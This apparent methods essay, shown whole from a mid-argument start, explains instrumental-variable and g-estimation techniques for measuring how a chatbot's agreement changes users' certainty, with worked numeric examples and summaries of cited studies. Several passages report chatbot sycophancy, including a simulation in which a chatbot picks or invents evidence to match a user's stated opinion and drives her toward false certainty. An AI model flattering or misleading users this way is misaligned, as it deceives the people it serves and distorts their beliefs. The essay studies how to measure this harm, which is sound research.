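The estimate is zero when α equals the whole assignment effect, so an analyst who wants to know only whether agreement raises certainty can ask whether side effects alone could plausibly add 3 points. Estimating ψ exactly requires knowing much more about α.

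Vancak and Sjölander suggest asking subject experts for a range for α, or starting with values on either side of zero if no one can supply one. They also suggest that in a randomised trial with imperfect compliance, the design can rule out a failure of the exclusion restriction, so small values of α are enough. That reasoning fits a double-blind drug trial much better than a chatbot trial. A better source of values for α is a separate experiment that varies warmth or length and holds agreement fixed. In the imagined quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, a warm style didn't significantly change people's belief that they were right, which is some reason to expect a small α for warmth with that outcome.

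Picking one α and reporting only its interval is risky. In Vancak and Sjölander's simulations of linear models with 1,000 people, an α that was wrong by just 0.1 reduced the coverage of supposedly 95 percent intervals, which were about 0.4 wide, to below 70 percent. If the plausible range for α in the chatbot example is 0 to 1, an interval for ψ that accounts for that whole range runs from 3 to 22.

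In their analysis of real data, they used mutations in a skin-protein gene as an instrument for vitamin D levels in 2,571 Danish adults, with death during follow-up as the outcome. If the instrument is valid (α = 0), the estimated odds ratio per unit of their scaled vitamin D measure is 0.21, which would be a large protective effect, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.01 to 4.4. The estimate stays protective as α increases from −0.15 to 0.50, falling from 0.60 to 0.02. However, the interval includes 1, which means no effect, at every value of α they report up to 0.25. The consistent direction is therefore weak evidence that vitamin D protects people.

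### Separating features with the model's internal representations

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) takes a different approach to bundled features. As an open model writes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. These numbers contain information about the text's other features, including ones the researcher didn't think to measure.

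Researchers have the model write texts, or repeat existing ones word for word, and show each text to a randomly chosen person. They then train a neural network to predict people's responses from the model's representation of each text and from whether the text has the feature of interest. The network reduces the representation to a smaller summary of everything else in the text that affects the response. The researchers estimate the feature's effect by comparing texts with similar summaries.

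Imai and Nakamura applied this to 5,291 ratings of political candidates' biographies, of which 7 percent mentioned military experience. They had Llama 3 repeat the biographies and estimated that military experience raised ratings by 4.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods gave −4.3 and 45.7. The new estimate is more believable, but nobody knows the true effect in that experiment. Their simulations are better evidence because the true effect is known. In the simulations, the method had less bias than the alternatives and its intervals had about the right coverage, as long as one key assumption held.

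The method assumes separability, which means that the feature can be changed without changing the other features that affect the response. When Imai and Nakamura deliberately chose overlapping features, every method they tested failed, including their own. One warning sign is that a summary predicts almost perfectly whether a text has the feature, which leaves almost no similar texts without the feature for comparison. They also suggest asking a person or a model to edit only the feature, then collecting new responses and checking that the estimate stays the same. But a researcher who can make such edits reliably could simply randomise people between the original and edited texts.

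Agreement seems separable from warmth, since a reply can agree coldly. But when the user's claim is false, every reply that agrees with it is wrong, so agreement can't be separated from accuracy. No analysis of the representations can estimate the effect that agreeing with a false claim would have if the reply were accurate.

The method has other requirements that suit prepared texts better than live chat. The feature must be either present or absent, whereas an agreement rate varies by degree. The prompts must be random, but in a conversation the user writes half of what the model receives. The model must have no memory and always write the same text for the same input. Researchers also need access to the model's internal numbers, so they can't study ChatGPT from outside this way. Imai and Nakamura extend the method to features that people perceive differently, using the actual feature as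 an instrument for the perceived one, but the extension still concerns a single text.

For a month-long chat trial, the method could therefore help most through a side experiment. Researchers could show people single replies from an open model and estimate how much warmth alone changes their certainty. They could then multiply that estimate by the difference in warmth between the trial's two versions to get a starting value for α. This value would be rough, because a month of warm replies may affect people more than a single reply does.

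## Curved dose effects and users who respond differently

An instrument that changes only agreement still leaves two difficulties. Extra agreement may have less effect on someone who already gets plenty of it, and two people who get the same dose may respond differently. In the steering-vector trial, attachment peaked at a moderate intensity, which is a reason to take curved dose effects seriously.

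### Why two versions can't reveal a curve

The simplest curved blip function adds a squared term:

effect = ψ₁A + ψ₂A².

If ψ₂ is negative, each extra unit of agreement adds less than the one before. The subtraction becomes H(ψ₁, ψ₂) = Y − ψ₁A − ψ₂A², and at the true values of ψ₁ and ψ₂, H has the same average in every version. Here is a made-up trial with three versions.

| Version | Mean dose | Mean squared dose | Mean certainty | H(9, 0) | H(20, −10) |
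|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.4 | 0.18 | 56.2 | 52.6 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.27 | 57.3 | 52.8 | 50 |
| Agreeable | 0.7 | 0.51 | 58.9 | 52.6 | 50 |

With only the blunt and agreeable versions and no covariates, the researcher has one equation:

0.30ψ₁ + 0.33ψ₂ = 2.7.

A straight line with ψ₁ = 9 solves it, but so do curves with ψ₁ = 20 and ψ₂ = −10, or ψ₁ = −2 and ψ₂ = 10. At a dose of 0.80, the three solutions give effects of 7.2, 9.6 and 4.8 points. An analyst who reports 9 has assumed a straight line. Vansteelandt and Joffe note that with a two-valued instrument, only further untestable assumptions can identify a nonlinear effect. *Data-adaptive doubly robust instrumental variable methods for treatment effect heterogeneity* points out that the problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no dose, since a line always fits two points.

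Differences between groups of users can supply a second equation, as they did for the direct effect, but the analyst must then assume that every group has the same curve.

The third version supplies a second equation without that assumption. Comparing the blunt version with the ordinary one gives a slope of 1.1 / 0.1 = 11, and comparing it with the agreeable one gives 2.7 / 0.3 = 9. No straight line has both slopes. The two equations are

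0.10ψ₁ + 0.09ψ₂ = 1.1

0.30ψ₁ + 0.33ψ₂ = 2.7.

Subtracting three times the first equation from the second leaves 0.06ψ₂ = −0.6, so ψ₂ is −10 and ψ₁ is 20. On this curve, going from 50 to 60 percent agreement adds 0.9 points of certainty, while going from 80 to 90 percent adds 0.3. The 0.3 figure depends more on the formula, because no version has an average dose above 0.7.

The calculation needs the average of users' squared doses, which can differ from the square of the average dose. Suppose the agreeable version made doses more uneven, so that its mean squared dose was 0.54 and its mean certainty was 58.6. An analyst who squared the three average doses instead would get estimates of 24.5 and −15.

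Detecting curvature also takes many more users. With a residual standard deviation of 25 points, a trial needs about 2,700 users for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in certainty between the blunt and agreeable versions, but about 570,000 for the same chance of detecting that ψ₂ differs from zero. Spreading the versions out to average doses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would reduce the 570,000 to about 27,000.

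Even a clear difference between the slopes doesn't prove that anyone's response is curved. Suppose every user responds in a straight line, but going from no agreement to complete agreement adds 5 points for half of them and 15 for the other half. If the ordinary version raises the two halves' doses by 0.08 and 0.12, respectively, its slope is 11. If the agreeable version raises them by 0.36 and 0.24, its slope is 9. These figures give the same average doses and outcomes as the table.

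### Whose curve it is

The 9.6-point effect at a dose of 0.80 describes only the users who received that dose. Applying the curve to everyone requires another assumption, that a dose would have the same average effect on people who didn't receive it as on those who did. Vansteelandt and Joffe call this assumption "no current treatment interaction".

They also give a correction for when it fails. Let r be the difference between those two effects. The average effect of the dose on everyone is then

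effect among recipients − r × share of people who didn't receive it.

If 10 percent of users received a dose of 0.80, and their effect of 9.6 is 3 points larger than the effect for other users, the average effect for everyone is 9.6 − 3 × 0.90 = 6.9. The analyst cannot estimate this difference, r, from the data, and so has to assume that it is zero or try several values.

For chatbots, r could be positive or negative. People who enjoy agreement may draw more of it from the chatbot and be more easily swayed by it, which would make r positive. But r could be negative if people who are already sure of themselves draw more agreement, because they have less room to become more certain.

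For a yes-or-no dose, the assumption sometimes follows from others. Suppose that neither the effect on recipients nor the effect the dose would have had on non-recipients depends on the version. Suppose also that the version is a valid instrument for outcomes both with and without the dose. Then g-estimation can either subtract the effect on recipients from their outcomes or add the effect on non-recipients to theirs. Both calculations give the assignment effect divided by the first stage, so the effects on recipients and non-recipients must be equal.

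### Choosing the fourth assumption

*Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* lists four options for the fourth assumption required for a single estimate. The strictest is that the treatment affects everyone equally, which is hard to believe of any AI behaviour. For example, on a certainty scale that stops at 100, someone who would be at 95 without the AI's agreement can gain at most 5 points, while someone who would be at 60 could gain 40.

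G-estimation usually relies on the weaker assumption that the effect of a given dose doesn't vary with the instrument. The ceiling could make this false too, because assertive users may start nearer the top of the scale and have less room to move up. *Understanding the Assumptions Underlying Instrumental Variable Analyses* describes this kind of assumption as usually unreasonable when an unmeasured confounder also changes the size of the effect.

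Effects can differ between people under monotonicity, which means that the version never moves anyone's dose in the wrong direction. If each person's response to dose is a straight line, the estimate is then an average of people's effects, weighted by how far the version shifts each person's dose.

Suppose two equal groups have effects of 5 and 15, and the version shifts their doses by 0.3 and 0.1. The assignment effect is 0.5 × 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points and the first stage is 0.2, so the estimate is 7.5, while the average effect is 10. A different prompt that shifted the doses by 0.1 and 0.3 would give 12.5, even though both prompts are valid instruments and the groups' effects are the same. Monotonicity also fails if flattery makes some users test the chatbot.

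The gap between the estimate and the average has a simple formula when responses are straight lines:

estimate = average effect + covariance of effect and shift / first stage.

In the example, the covariance is −0.5, because the users who move furthest respond least. Dividing by 0.2 gives −2.5, the difference between 7.5 and 10.

The covariance is zero if everyone's dose shifts equally or everyone's effect is equal. Wang and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) propose two conditions based on this idea for yes-or-no treatments in *Bounded, efficient and multiply robust estimation of average treatment effects*. Among people with the same recorded covariates, either no unobserved confounder changes how far the instrument shifts the treatment, or none changes how much the treatment affects the outcome. Either condition is enough to identify the average effect over everyone, without assuming monotonicity.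 The guide's remaining option, "no simultaneous heterogeneity", allows both the shift and the effect to vary, as long as they vary independently.

Equal shifts seem unlikely for a chatbot that follows written instructions. Fresh and Shin's therapist and troll are a clear counterexample. Steering vectors may produce more nearly equal shifts, because users' requests barely changed the strongly steered model's style.

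Wang and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that their conditions can't be tested from data on the instrument, treatment, outcome and covariates alone. But an AI company can get information that medical researchers lack by sending each user's opening message to both versions several times and measuring how far the agreement rate moves. If it moves much more for users who were already certain before the trial, the assumption of equal shifts across users is doubtful. This check works only for first replies, because later messages depend on what the user read.

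The ceiling on the certainty scale again makes equal effects doubtful. But if agreement affects nobody, every effect is zero and so they are equal, which means a test of whether agreement has any effect doesn't depend on this assumption.

Wang and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend measuring as many causes of the treatment and outcome as possible, even when the instrument is randomised. If the two groups in the example are new and experienced users, the analyst can estimate their effects of 5 and 15 separately and average them to get 10. A questionnaire on assertiveness before the trial would serve the same purpose.

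An analyst who makes separate estimates also has to choose which average to report. Suppose the dose is yes or no, such as whether the AI endorsed the user's side in a quarrel, and half of each group gets each version.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of endorsement | 5 points | 15 points |
| Endorsed by the less agreeable version | 20% | 50% |
| Endorsed by the more agreeable version | 50% | 60% |

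The average effect is 10 points among all users, 7.5 among users whose endorsement depends on the version (assuming monotonicity), and 11.1 among users who received an endorsement.

*Average Treatment Effect Estimation with Non-binary Instrumental Variables* (2025) allows instruments with many levels, which would suit the five steering intensities, but it still requires a binary treatment.

### Testing whether effects differ

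Using two strengths of the same instrument allows a partial test of whether the effect differs between people. *Nested Instrumental Variables Analysis* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a US cancer-screening trial in which some centres asked for consent once and others, at first, asked twice. Compliance was 91.3 percent with one request and 71.2 percent with two. If everyone who complies after two requests would also comply after one, researchers can compare the effect of screening on people who comply either way with its effect on "switchers", who comply only when asked once.

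Suppose a mildly agreeable version of a chatbot raises the share of users who get an endorsement by 0.30 and average certainty by 1.8 points, while a strongly agreeable version raises them by 0.50 and 2.4 points. The effect of an endorsement on certainty is then 1.8 / 0.30 = 6 points among users whom both versions influence, and 0.6 / 0.20 = 3 points among those whom only the stronger version influences. In a large enough trial, that difference would be evidence that effects vary between people.

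The test is less clear for an agreement rate because a stronger version also moves the same people further along their own curves. A smaller effect per unit could therefore come from curvature rather than from differences between users.

### When the version multiplies everyone's chances

*The Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer option. It assumes that the instrument multiplies everyone's chance of treatment by the same factor, whatever their unobserved traits, instead of shifting it by the same amount. This assumption identifies the effect on people who received the treatment, without restricting how effects differ between them.

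In this example, users are split into two groups of equal size. Without an endorsement, assertive users would have a certainty of 70 and other users would have a certainty of 50. An endorsement would add 5 points for assertive users and 15 for the others. The more agreeable version doubles everyone's chance of an endorsement.

| | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive users endorsed | 40% | 80% |
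| Other users endorsed | 20% | 40% |
| All users endorsed | 30% | 60% |
| Average certainty, counting endorsed users as 0 | 41 | 22 |

The last row falls by 19 points because the more agreeable version endorses an additional 30 percent of users. Without endorsement, these additional users would average 19 / 0.30 = 63.3. Doubling keeps the mix of endorsed users at two assertive users for every other user, so endorsed users in general would also average 63.3 without endorsement. With endorsement, they average 71.7, so endorsement raised their certainty by 8.3 points.

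The ordinary ratio also gives 8.3 here. The new method becomes useful if the more agreeable version's endorsements are more enthusiastic and add 3 more points for the users who get them. The ordinary ratio then rises to 14.3. The new method still estimates the outcome without endorsement as 63.3, because it uses only users who didn't get an endorsement. Its estimate of the effect is 10.3, which is the true average effect of the endorsements people received.

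*The Multiplicative Quasi-Instrumental Variable Model* (Liu, Park and colleagues, 2026) also allows the instrument to affect everyone's outcome directly. Suppose the more agreeable version adds 1 point for every user through its tone. The mix of endorsed users is the same under both versions, so the difference between their averages, 72.7 and 71.7, is the direct effect. The ordinary ratio is 3.5 / 0.30 = 11.7, and subtracting 1 / 0.30 brings it back to 8.3.

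This result is attractive for chatbots, where the exclusion restriction is hard to satisfy. But it requires the direct effect to be the same whether or not a user is endorsed, and whatever their unobserved traits. The extra enthusiasm in the earlier case would break this condition, because only endorsed users experience it.

The multiplicative model is a somewhat plausible description of a chat, because it can arise when a treatment occurs only if two independent causes are both present. For example, an endorsement might require a user who asks for support and a version that tends to give it. However, the model can't hold for common behaviours. If assertive users already get an endorsement 70 percent of the time, no version can double their chance. Both papers also cover only yes-or-no treatments, so neither applies directly to an agreement rate.

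### Yes-or-no outcomes

The outcome may also be yes or no, such as whether someone submits a wrong answer. Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points for each unit of agreement can then give probabilities below zero. Two other structural mean models use ratios instead of differences.

A log model says that a dose of A multiplies the chance of the outcome by exp(ψA). Instead of subtracting the effect, g-estimation divides it out:

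H(ψ) = Y × exp(−ψA).

In a logistic model, the dose multiplies the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 24 percent of users with a dose of 0.80 submit a wrong answer, and ψ is 0.5. The multiplier is exp(0.5 × 0.80) = 1.49. Under the log model, 24 / 1.49 = 16.1 percent of them would have submitted a wrong answer without any agreement. Under the logistic model, the figure is 17.5 percent.

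Unlike the log model, the logistic model never predicts a chance above 100 percent. But it is harder to fit, because the analyst can't remove the effect from an individual yes or no. The analyst first needs a model that predicts each user's chance of the outcome from the dose, version and covariates, and Vansteelandt and Joffe warn that this model can contradict the instrumental assumptions. One way they describe to avoid this is to let the prediction vary freely with the instrument within each covariate group.

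Neither model avoids the problem of curved dose effects. According to *On Instrumental Variables Estimation of Causal Odds Ratios* (2012), the usual logistic model assumes that the effect on the log odds is linear in the dose and doesn't vary with the instrument, because the standard instrumental conditions can't identify departures from either assumption.

The estimate can also depend on whether we assume that effects are equal across users in percentage points or as ratios. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* shows, for a trial of colorectal cancer screening, that the two assumptions lead to different estimators. Suppose endorsement raises the chance of a wrong answer from 10 to 20 percent among users whom the version influences, and other users have a 30 percent chance without endorsement. Endorsement would raise the other users' chance to 40 percent if effects are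 equal in percentage points, or to 60 percent if the ratios are equal. If the groups are the same size, the average effect is 10 percentage points under the first assumption and 20 under the second, and we can't tell from the trial which is right.

### Small shifts from the current dose

Many of these difficulties come from asking about doses far from what people receive. A company is more likely to make its model slightly blunter than to stop it from agreeing with users altogether. Statisticians call a rule that changes each person's usual dose a modified treatment policy. *Structural Nested Mean Models for Modified Treatment Policies* (Shahn, 2025) includes the example of exercising 20 minutes longer than you normally would.

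The blip function then compares the dose a person received with the modified one, so no common reference dose is needed. On the curve in the three-version example, cutting everyone's agreement rate by five percentage points lowers certainty by about 0.6 points for a user who started at 40 percent and about 0.2 points for one who started at 80 percent.

Shahn estimates such effects under either of two assumptions. The first, a form of ignorability, is that users at 80 percent would have had the same average outcome at 75 percent as similar users who received 75. The second is that the two groups' outcomes would have changed equally over time, which allows for some unobserved confounding. Shahn illustrates the method by estimating how a five-point drop in workplace mobility would have affected Covid cases in US counties around June 2020. The estimates suggest fewer cases, but every confidence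 interval includes zero.

These structural models don't seem to have been extended to instruments yet, and Shahn lists that as future work. Related methods mostly use other assumptions. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) relies on recorded covariates to remove confounding. *Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) uses measured proxies for the unobserved confounder instead of an instrument. It also proposes tapering the shift near the top of the range, which would be useful for agreement rates because a user at 98 percent can't go up by five points.

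For the special case of spatial data, *An Instrumental Variables Framework to Unite Spatial Confounding Methods* (2024) identifies the effects of modified treatment policies after adjusting for covariates and the smooth geographical trend in exposure. An experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two chatbots has no comparable trend to adjust for.

Small shifts can still make an instrument more informative. In the earlier trial with only the blunt and agreeable versions, in equal numbers, the three curves that fit the averages differ at a dose of 0.80, but all have an average slope of 9 across the trial's users. Under each curve, then, raising everyone's agreement rate by one percentage point would add about 0.09 points of certainty on average. The average slopes match exactly because the curves are quadratic and doses are equally spread out in both versions. In most real trials, they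 would match only approximately.

Lin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments*, look for a way to shift each person's dose by a tiny amount without making the average outcome worse, even when the instrument leaves the curve unknown. They choose the curve with the smallest average squared slope among all those that fit the data, and move each dose uphill on that curve. Any mixture of two curves that fit also fits, so moving from the chosen curve towards the true one can't reduce the average squared slope. The slopes of the two curves therefore point the same way on average, unless the chosen curve is flat.

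In the paper's example, a drug's effect is a weighted sum of a slow wave and a fast wave, and a two-valued instrument identifies only the sum of their coefficients, which is 2. The true coefficients are 3 and −1. A common way to settle such ambiguity is to choose the curve with the smallest average squared height, which gives 1 and 1. Adjusting doses along that curve's slope makes the average outcome worse, at a rate of 0.5 per unit of step size. The recommended rule gives 1.6 and 0.4, and following its slope improves the average outcome at a rate of 1.6. Some patients still do worse, because the rule guarantees improvement only on average.

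Lin and Syrgkanis assume that everyone has the same response curve, apart from a constant that differs between people. A company worried about overconfidence could use their method to judge whether to make its chatbot slightly blunter for users at a given agreement rate. The method wouldn't estimate the full effect of that change, and the result could be misleading if users at the same rate respond in opposite ways.

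## Doses repeated over turns and weeks

The analyses so far treat a month of agreement as one dose. But a user may get hundreds of replies, and each one can change what the user writes next. Agreement makes people more certain, so they write more assertively, and assertive messages draw more agreement. This week's dose therefore depends partly on how last week's dose affected the user.

A company may also want to know when agreement has its effect. If the first week matters most, the company could make the chatbot blunter for new users and worry less about everyone else. Finding out requires estimating a separate effect for each week, and one coin flip at the start of the month usually isn't enough to do that.

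### A simulation of the feedback

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. She starts out undecided. In each round she states an opinion, and the more she believes something, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. With a fixed probability, it replies sycophantically by picking or inventing whatever evidence best supports the opinion she just stated. Otherwise it honestly reports one of the two pieces at random. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to learn from evidence.

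They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent certain of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic, and was significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot even when a tenth of replies were. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, whatever the user had said, misled fewer users at every level. So in the simulation, the feedback between user and chatbot misled more users than false evidence alone.

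Limiting the chatbot to true evidence reduced these spirals but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also reduced them. Spirals among warned users became less common once at least 60 percent of replies were sycophantic, because sycophancy that frequent is easy to detect.

The simulation contains no measurements of real people. The simulated user learns only from the chatbot, while real people also read the news and talk to friends. The simulation also covers only half of the loop, because the chance of a sycophantic reply stays the same even as the user grows more certain and her statements become more one-sided. If half of the replies are sycophantic, the chatbot supports her stated opinion 75 percent of the time while she is undecided, but only 70 percent of the time once she is sure of the falsehood, because honest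 evidence usually contradicts it. Dubois and colleagues found evidence that assertive wording draws more agreement, but only in single messages. Neither study followed real people through the whole loop.

### Adjusting for certainty halfway through

Suppose researchers measure users' certainty at the end of week 1 and again at the end of week 2. The first score affects both the agreement users draw in week 2 and their final certainty, which seems like a reason to add it to a regression. But that score is also a result of the agreement they received in week 1.

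In this made-up example, a coin flip sets each user's agreement rate in week 1, and everyone gets the same rate in week 2. Nobody recorded who is assertive.

| Agreement in week 1 | Users | Certainty after week 1 | Certainty after week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Not assertive | 55 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | Assertive | 57 | 62.0 |
| 0.7 | Not assertive | 57 | 59.2 |
| 0.7 | Assertive | 59 | 63.2 |

The extra 0.2 of agreement adds 1.2 points to everybody's final certainty, so the true effect is 1.2 / 0.2 = 6. A regression that adjusts for the midway score compares people who had the same midway score. Among those at 57, users with less agreement ended at 62 and users with more agreement ended at 59.2, so the regression gives an effect of −2.8 / 0.2 = −14, which has the wrong sign. This happens because the users who reached 57 with less agreement are all assertive, and the ones who reached it with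 more agreement are not.

Leaving out the midway score doesn't work either once doses vary in week 2. Users who are already certain draw more agreement from the AI that week, so the week 2 estimate includes the effect of their earlier certainty.

Ordinary g-estimation avoids this problem by adjusting for the midway score in only one of its two steps. The analyst first estimates the effect of the week 2 dose, adjusting for the midway score, and subtracts that effect from everyone's outcome, then estimates the effect of the week 1 dose without that adjustment. However, the method requires a record of everything that affects both the week 2 dose and the outcome. If assertiveness affects that dose in ways the midway score doesn't capture, the analyst needs an instrument.

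### A model for two weeks

Let A₁ and A₂ be the agreement rates in the two weeks and Y the certainty at the end. Write Y(A₁, 0) for the certainty a user would have after the agreement they actually received in week 1 and none in week 2, and Y(0, 0) for their certainty after none in either week. The structural nested mean model has one blip function for each week:

E[Y − Y(A₁, 0) | A₁, A₂, Z] = ψ₂A₂

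E[Y(A₁, 0) − Y(0, 0) | A₁, Z] = ψ₁A₁.

Z stands for the assignments made up to that week. The subtraction works backwards from the later dose:

H₂ = Y − ψ₂A₂

H₁ = H₂ − ψ₁A₁.

On average, H₂ is the certainty users would have had without agreement in week 2, and H₁ is the certainty they would have had without agreement in either week. If agreement in week 1 makes users lastingly more certain, that lasting effect counts toward ψ₁. If the week 1 agreement also leads them to elicit more agreement in week 2, the effect of the extra agreement counts toward ψ₂.

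Suppose the true effects are 6 for week 1 and 4 for week 2. A coin flip at the start gives half of the users a version that raises agreement by 0.2 in both weeks. Final certainty rises by 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 2 points, which gives the equation

0.2ψ₁ + 0.2ψ₂ = 2.

We can tell from this only that the two effects add up to 10. Effects of 6 and 4 fit, but so do 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. The single-dose method gives the same 10, which is the effect of going from no agreement to complete agreement in both weeks.

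Even that total depends on when the version raises agreement. A version that raises it by 0.3 in week 1 and 0.1 in week 2 has the same average first stage of 0.2, but it adds 2.2 points and gives an estimate of 11. With the two increases swapped, it adds 1.8 points and gives an estimate of 9. If feedback makes a version's effect on agreement grow over the month, the single-dose estimate gives more weight to the later weeks.

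### Randomising again in week 2

To separate the two effects, researchers can randomize every user again at the start of week 2, independently of the first assignment. Suppose the second assignment raises agreement by 0.2 in week 2 alone and raises final certainty by 0.8 points. Then ψ₂ = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The first assignment added 2 points to final certainty, of which 0.8 came from week 2 and the remaining 1.2 from week 1, so ψ₁ = 1.2 / 0.2 = 6.

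| First coin | Second coin | A₁ | A₂ | Average certainty | H₂ | H₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less agreement | Less agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 55 |
| Less agreement | More agreement | 0.5 | 0.7 | 60.8 | 58.0 | 55 |
| More agreement | Less agreement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 59.2 | 55 |
| More agreement | More agreement | 0.7 | 0.9 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 55 |

Subtracting the effect of week 2 removes the differences due to the second coin, and then subtracting the effect of week 1 removes those due to the first.

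The second assignment is a time-varying instrument and has to meet the same conditions as the first. The exclusion restriction may be harder to satisfy, since a sudden change in a chatbot's manner can unsettle people, whichever way it changes. The odds of the second coin can depend on a user's midway certainty, as long as the researchers record those odds and use them in the weight Z − E(Z | L).

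Separating the effects of the two weeks takes many more users. Under the same assumptions as before, a trial needs 4,900 users to detect the 2-point effect of the first assignment, about 30,600 to detect the 0.8-point effect of the second, and about 610,000 to detect a difference between the two weeks' effects.

### Restricting how effects change over time

If a trial has only one assignment, the analyst can measure the outcome repeatedly and make an assumption about how effects change. The four-week steering-vector trial would need such an assumption.

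Suppose the first assignment raises agreement by 0.2 in each week, and raises certainty by 0.8 points at the end of week 1 and by 2 points at the end of week 2. The effect of week 1 agreement on certainty that week is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If we assume that week 2 agreement also has an effect of 4 on certainty that week, it accounts for 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 of the final 2 points. The other 1.2 points must come from week 1 agreement, so we can estimate its lasting effect as 1.2 / 0.2 = 6 without a second coin flip. But if the week 2 effect is 5, the lasting effect of week 1 is also 5, and the data would look the same.

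In *Instrumental Variable methods to target Hypothetical Estimands with longitudinal repeated measures data*, Bowden, Madsen and colleagues (2024) used this approach for STEP 1, a trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide. The trial randomised 1,961 adults to weekly injections of the drug or a placebo for 68 weeks and weighed them at 12 visits. By the end, about 26 percent of the drug group and 31 percent of the placebo group had stopped treatment at least once, some only temporarily.

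Randomisation gives one equation for each of the 12 visits, but treatment at each visit can affect weight at that visit and at every later one, which makes 78 effects. Bowden and colleagues reduced these to two numbers, an immediate effect that is the same at every visit and a factor by which it shrinks or grows each week. They fitted the model by g-estimation, first counting only whether people took the drug and then also whether they took the placebo.

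| Analysis | Effect on weight at week 68, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment effect | −12.4 | −13.4 to −11.5 |
| Assuming ignorability | −14.4 | −15.3 to −13.5 |
| G-estimation, stopping the drug | −15.3 | −16.1 to −14.4 |
| G-estimation, stopping the drug or placebo | −14.8 | −15.6 to −13.9 |

The two g-estimation models give similar totals but opposite patterns over time. In the model that counts only the drug, the effect of an early dose grows by about 16 percent over the following 66 weeks, which Bowden and colleagues consider biologically implausible. In the model that also counts the placebo, it shrinks by about 22 percent. An analyst of chatbot data should probably also expect a fairly stable total and a much less certain division of that total between weeks.

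It is easier to establish whether treatment has any effect at all. If it has none, every effect is zero, so the assumed pattern over time is automatically right. Bowden and colleagues note that the test of no effect therefore doesn't depend on this assumption.

Angrist, Ferman and colleagues (2026) use a less rigid restriction in *Instrumental Variables with Time-Varying Exposure*, which re-analyses a trial of 5,179 patients with narrowed heart arteries. The trial assigned patients to either an invasive strategy, meant to restore blood flow with stents or bypass surgery, or medicines alone. After one year, 80 percent of the invasive group and 12 percent of the medicines-alone group had had one of these procedures. By year five, the figures were 83 and 29 percent.

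The restriction is that the first year since the procedure has the same average effect whichever follow-up year it falls in, as does each later year, though the effects of successive years can differ in any way. In year one, assignment raised a quality-of-life score by 3.23 points and the share of patients who had had the procedure by 0.68, so the effect was about 4.7 points. In year two, assignment raised the score by only 1.85 points. The gap in the share of patients with at least one year since the procedure was about 0.64, so the first-year effect alone would have produced a difference of 4.7 × 0.64 = 3.0 points. The second year must therefore have lowered the difference by 1.15 points. Dividing that change by 0.68, the gap in the share with two full years, gives a second-year effect of −1.7, so the total effect after two years is about 4.7 − 1.7 = 3.0 points.

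Angrist and colleagues carry out the whole calculation with two-stage least squares, and their figures for quality of life are below.

| Year | Assignment effect | Instrumental estimate | Comparison by treatment received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The benefit seems to last, though only 670 patients contributed to the year-five estimate, which has a 95 percent interval of about 0.5 to 7. Comparing patients by the treatment they received makes the procedure look less useful, mainly because those who would have had it under either assignment were sicker at the start. Their initial score was about 64, compared with about 75 for patients whose treatment depended on the assignment.

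Angrist and colleagues also tried the STEP 1 model on these data. It fitted poorly for chest pain, where the benefit was 5.3 points after one year and then settled at around 3. The model can't produce that pattern because it assumes that each year's contribution shrinks steadily and never changes sign. Agreement could have similar effects, for example if a chatbot's flattery impresses people at first and they later learn to discount it.

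Their own restriction suits a treatment that nobody can undo, because the time since the procedure then describes a patient's whole treatment history. But an AI's agreement with a user can change from one reply to the next. The closest equivalent is probably a lasting change of setting, such as a user switching to a more agreeable personality and keeping it. The restriction would then require the average effect of the first month after the switch to be the same whether that month is March or June, which could easily be false if the company updates the model in between.

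### Randomising single replies

Fresh and Shin suggest randomising inside the conversation. At chosen turns, the researcher randomly picks the AI's next message from possible replies to the conversation so far, for instance one that agrees and one that disagrees. Medical researchers already re-randomise patients partway through treatment in sequential multiple assignment randomised trials, usually to find the best rule for adapting treatment to each patient.

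A researcher who uses a prepared reply doesn't need an instrument. If they use an instruction to agree as the instrument instead, they should remove it before the next turn, or it will change later replies too.

Fresh and Shin define the effect of a randomised reply as the difference in the final outcome between two possible next messages after the same history, with the rest of the conversation left to continue naturally. If an agreeing reply encourages the user and draws more agreement later, this effect includes the effect of the later agreement. The blip function for the same reply excludes it, because the function holds later agreement at the reference dose.

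Adding up the effects of separate replies can therefore count the same agreement twice. The same problem arises across weeks in the two-week example if complete agreement in week 1 also raises the agreement rate in week 2 by 0.5. The total effect of week 1, including its effect through week 2, is then 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 points. Adding the 4 points for week 2 gives 12, but complete agreement in both weeks adds only 6 + 4 = 10.

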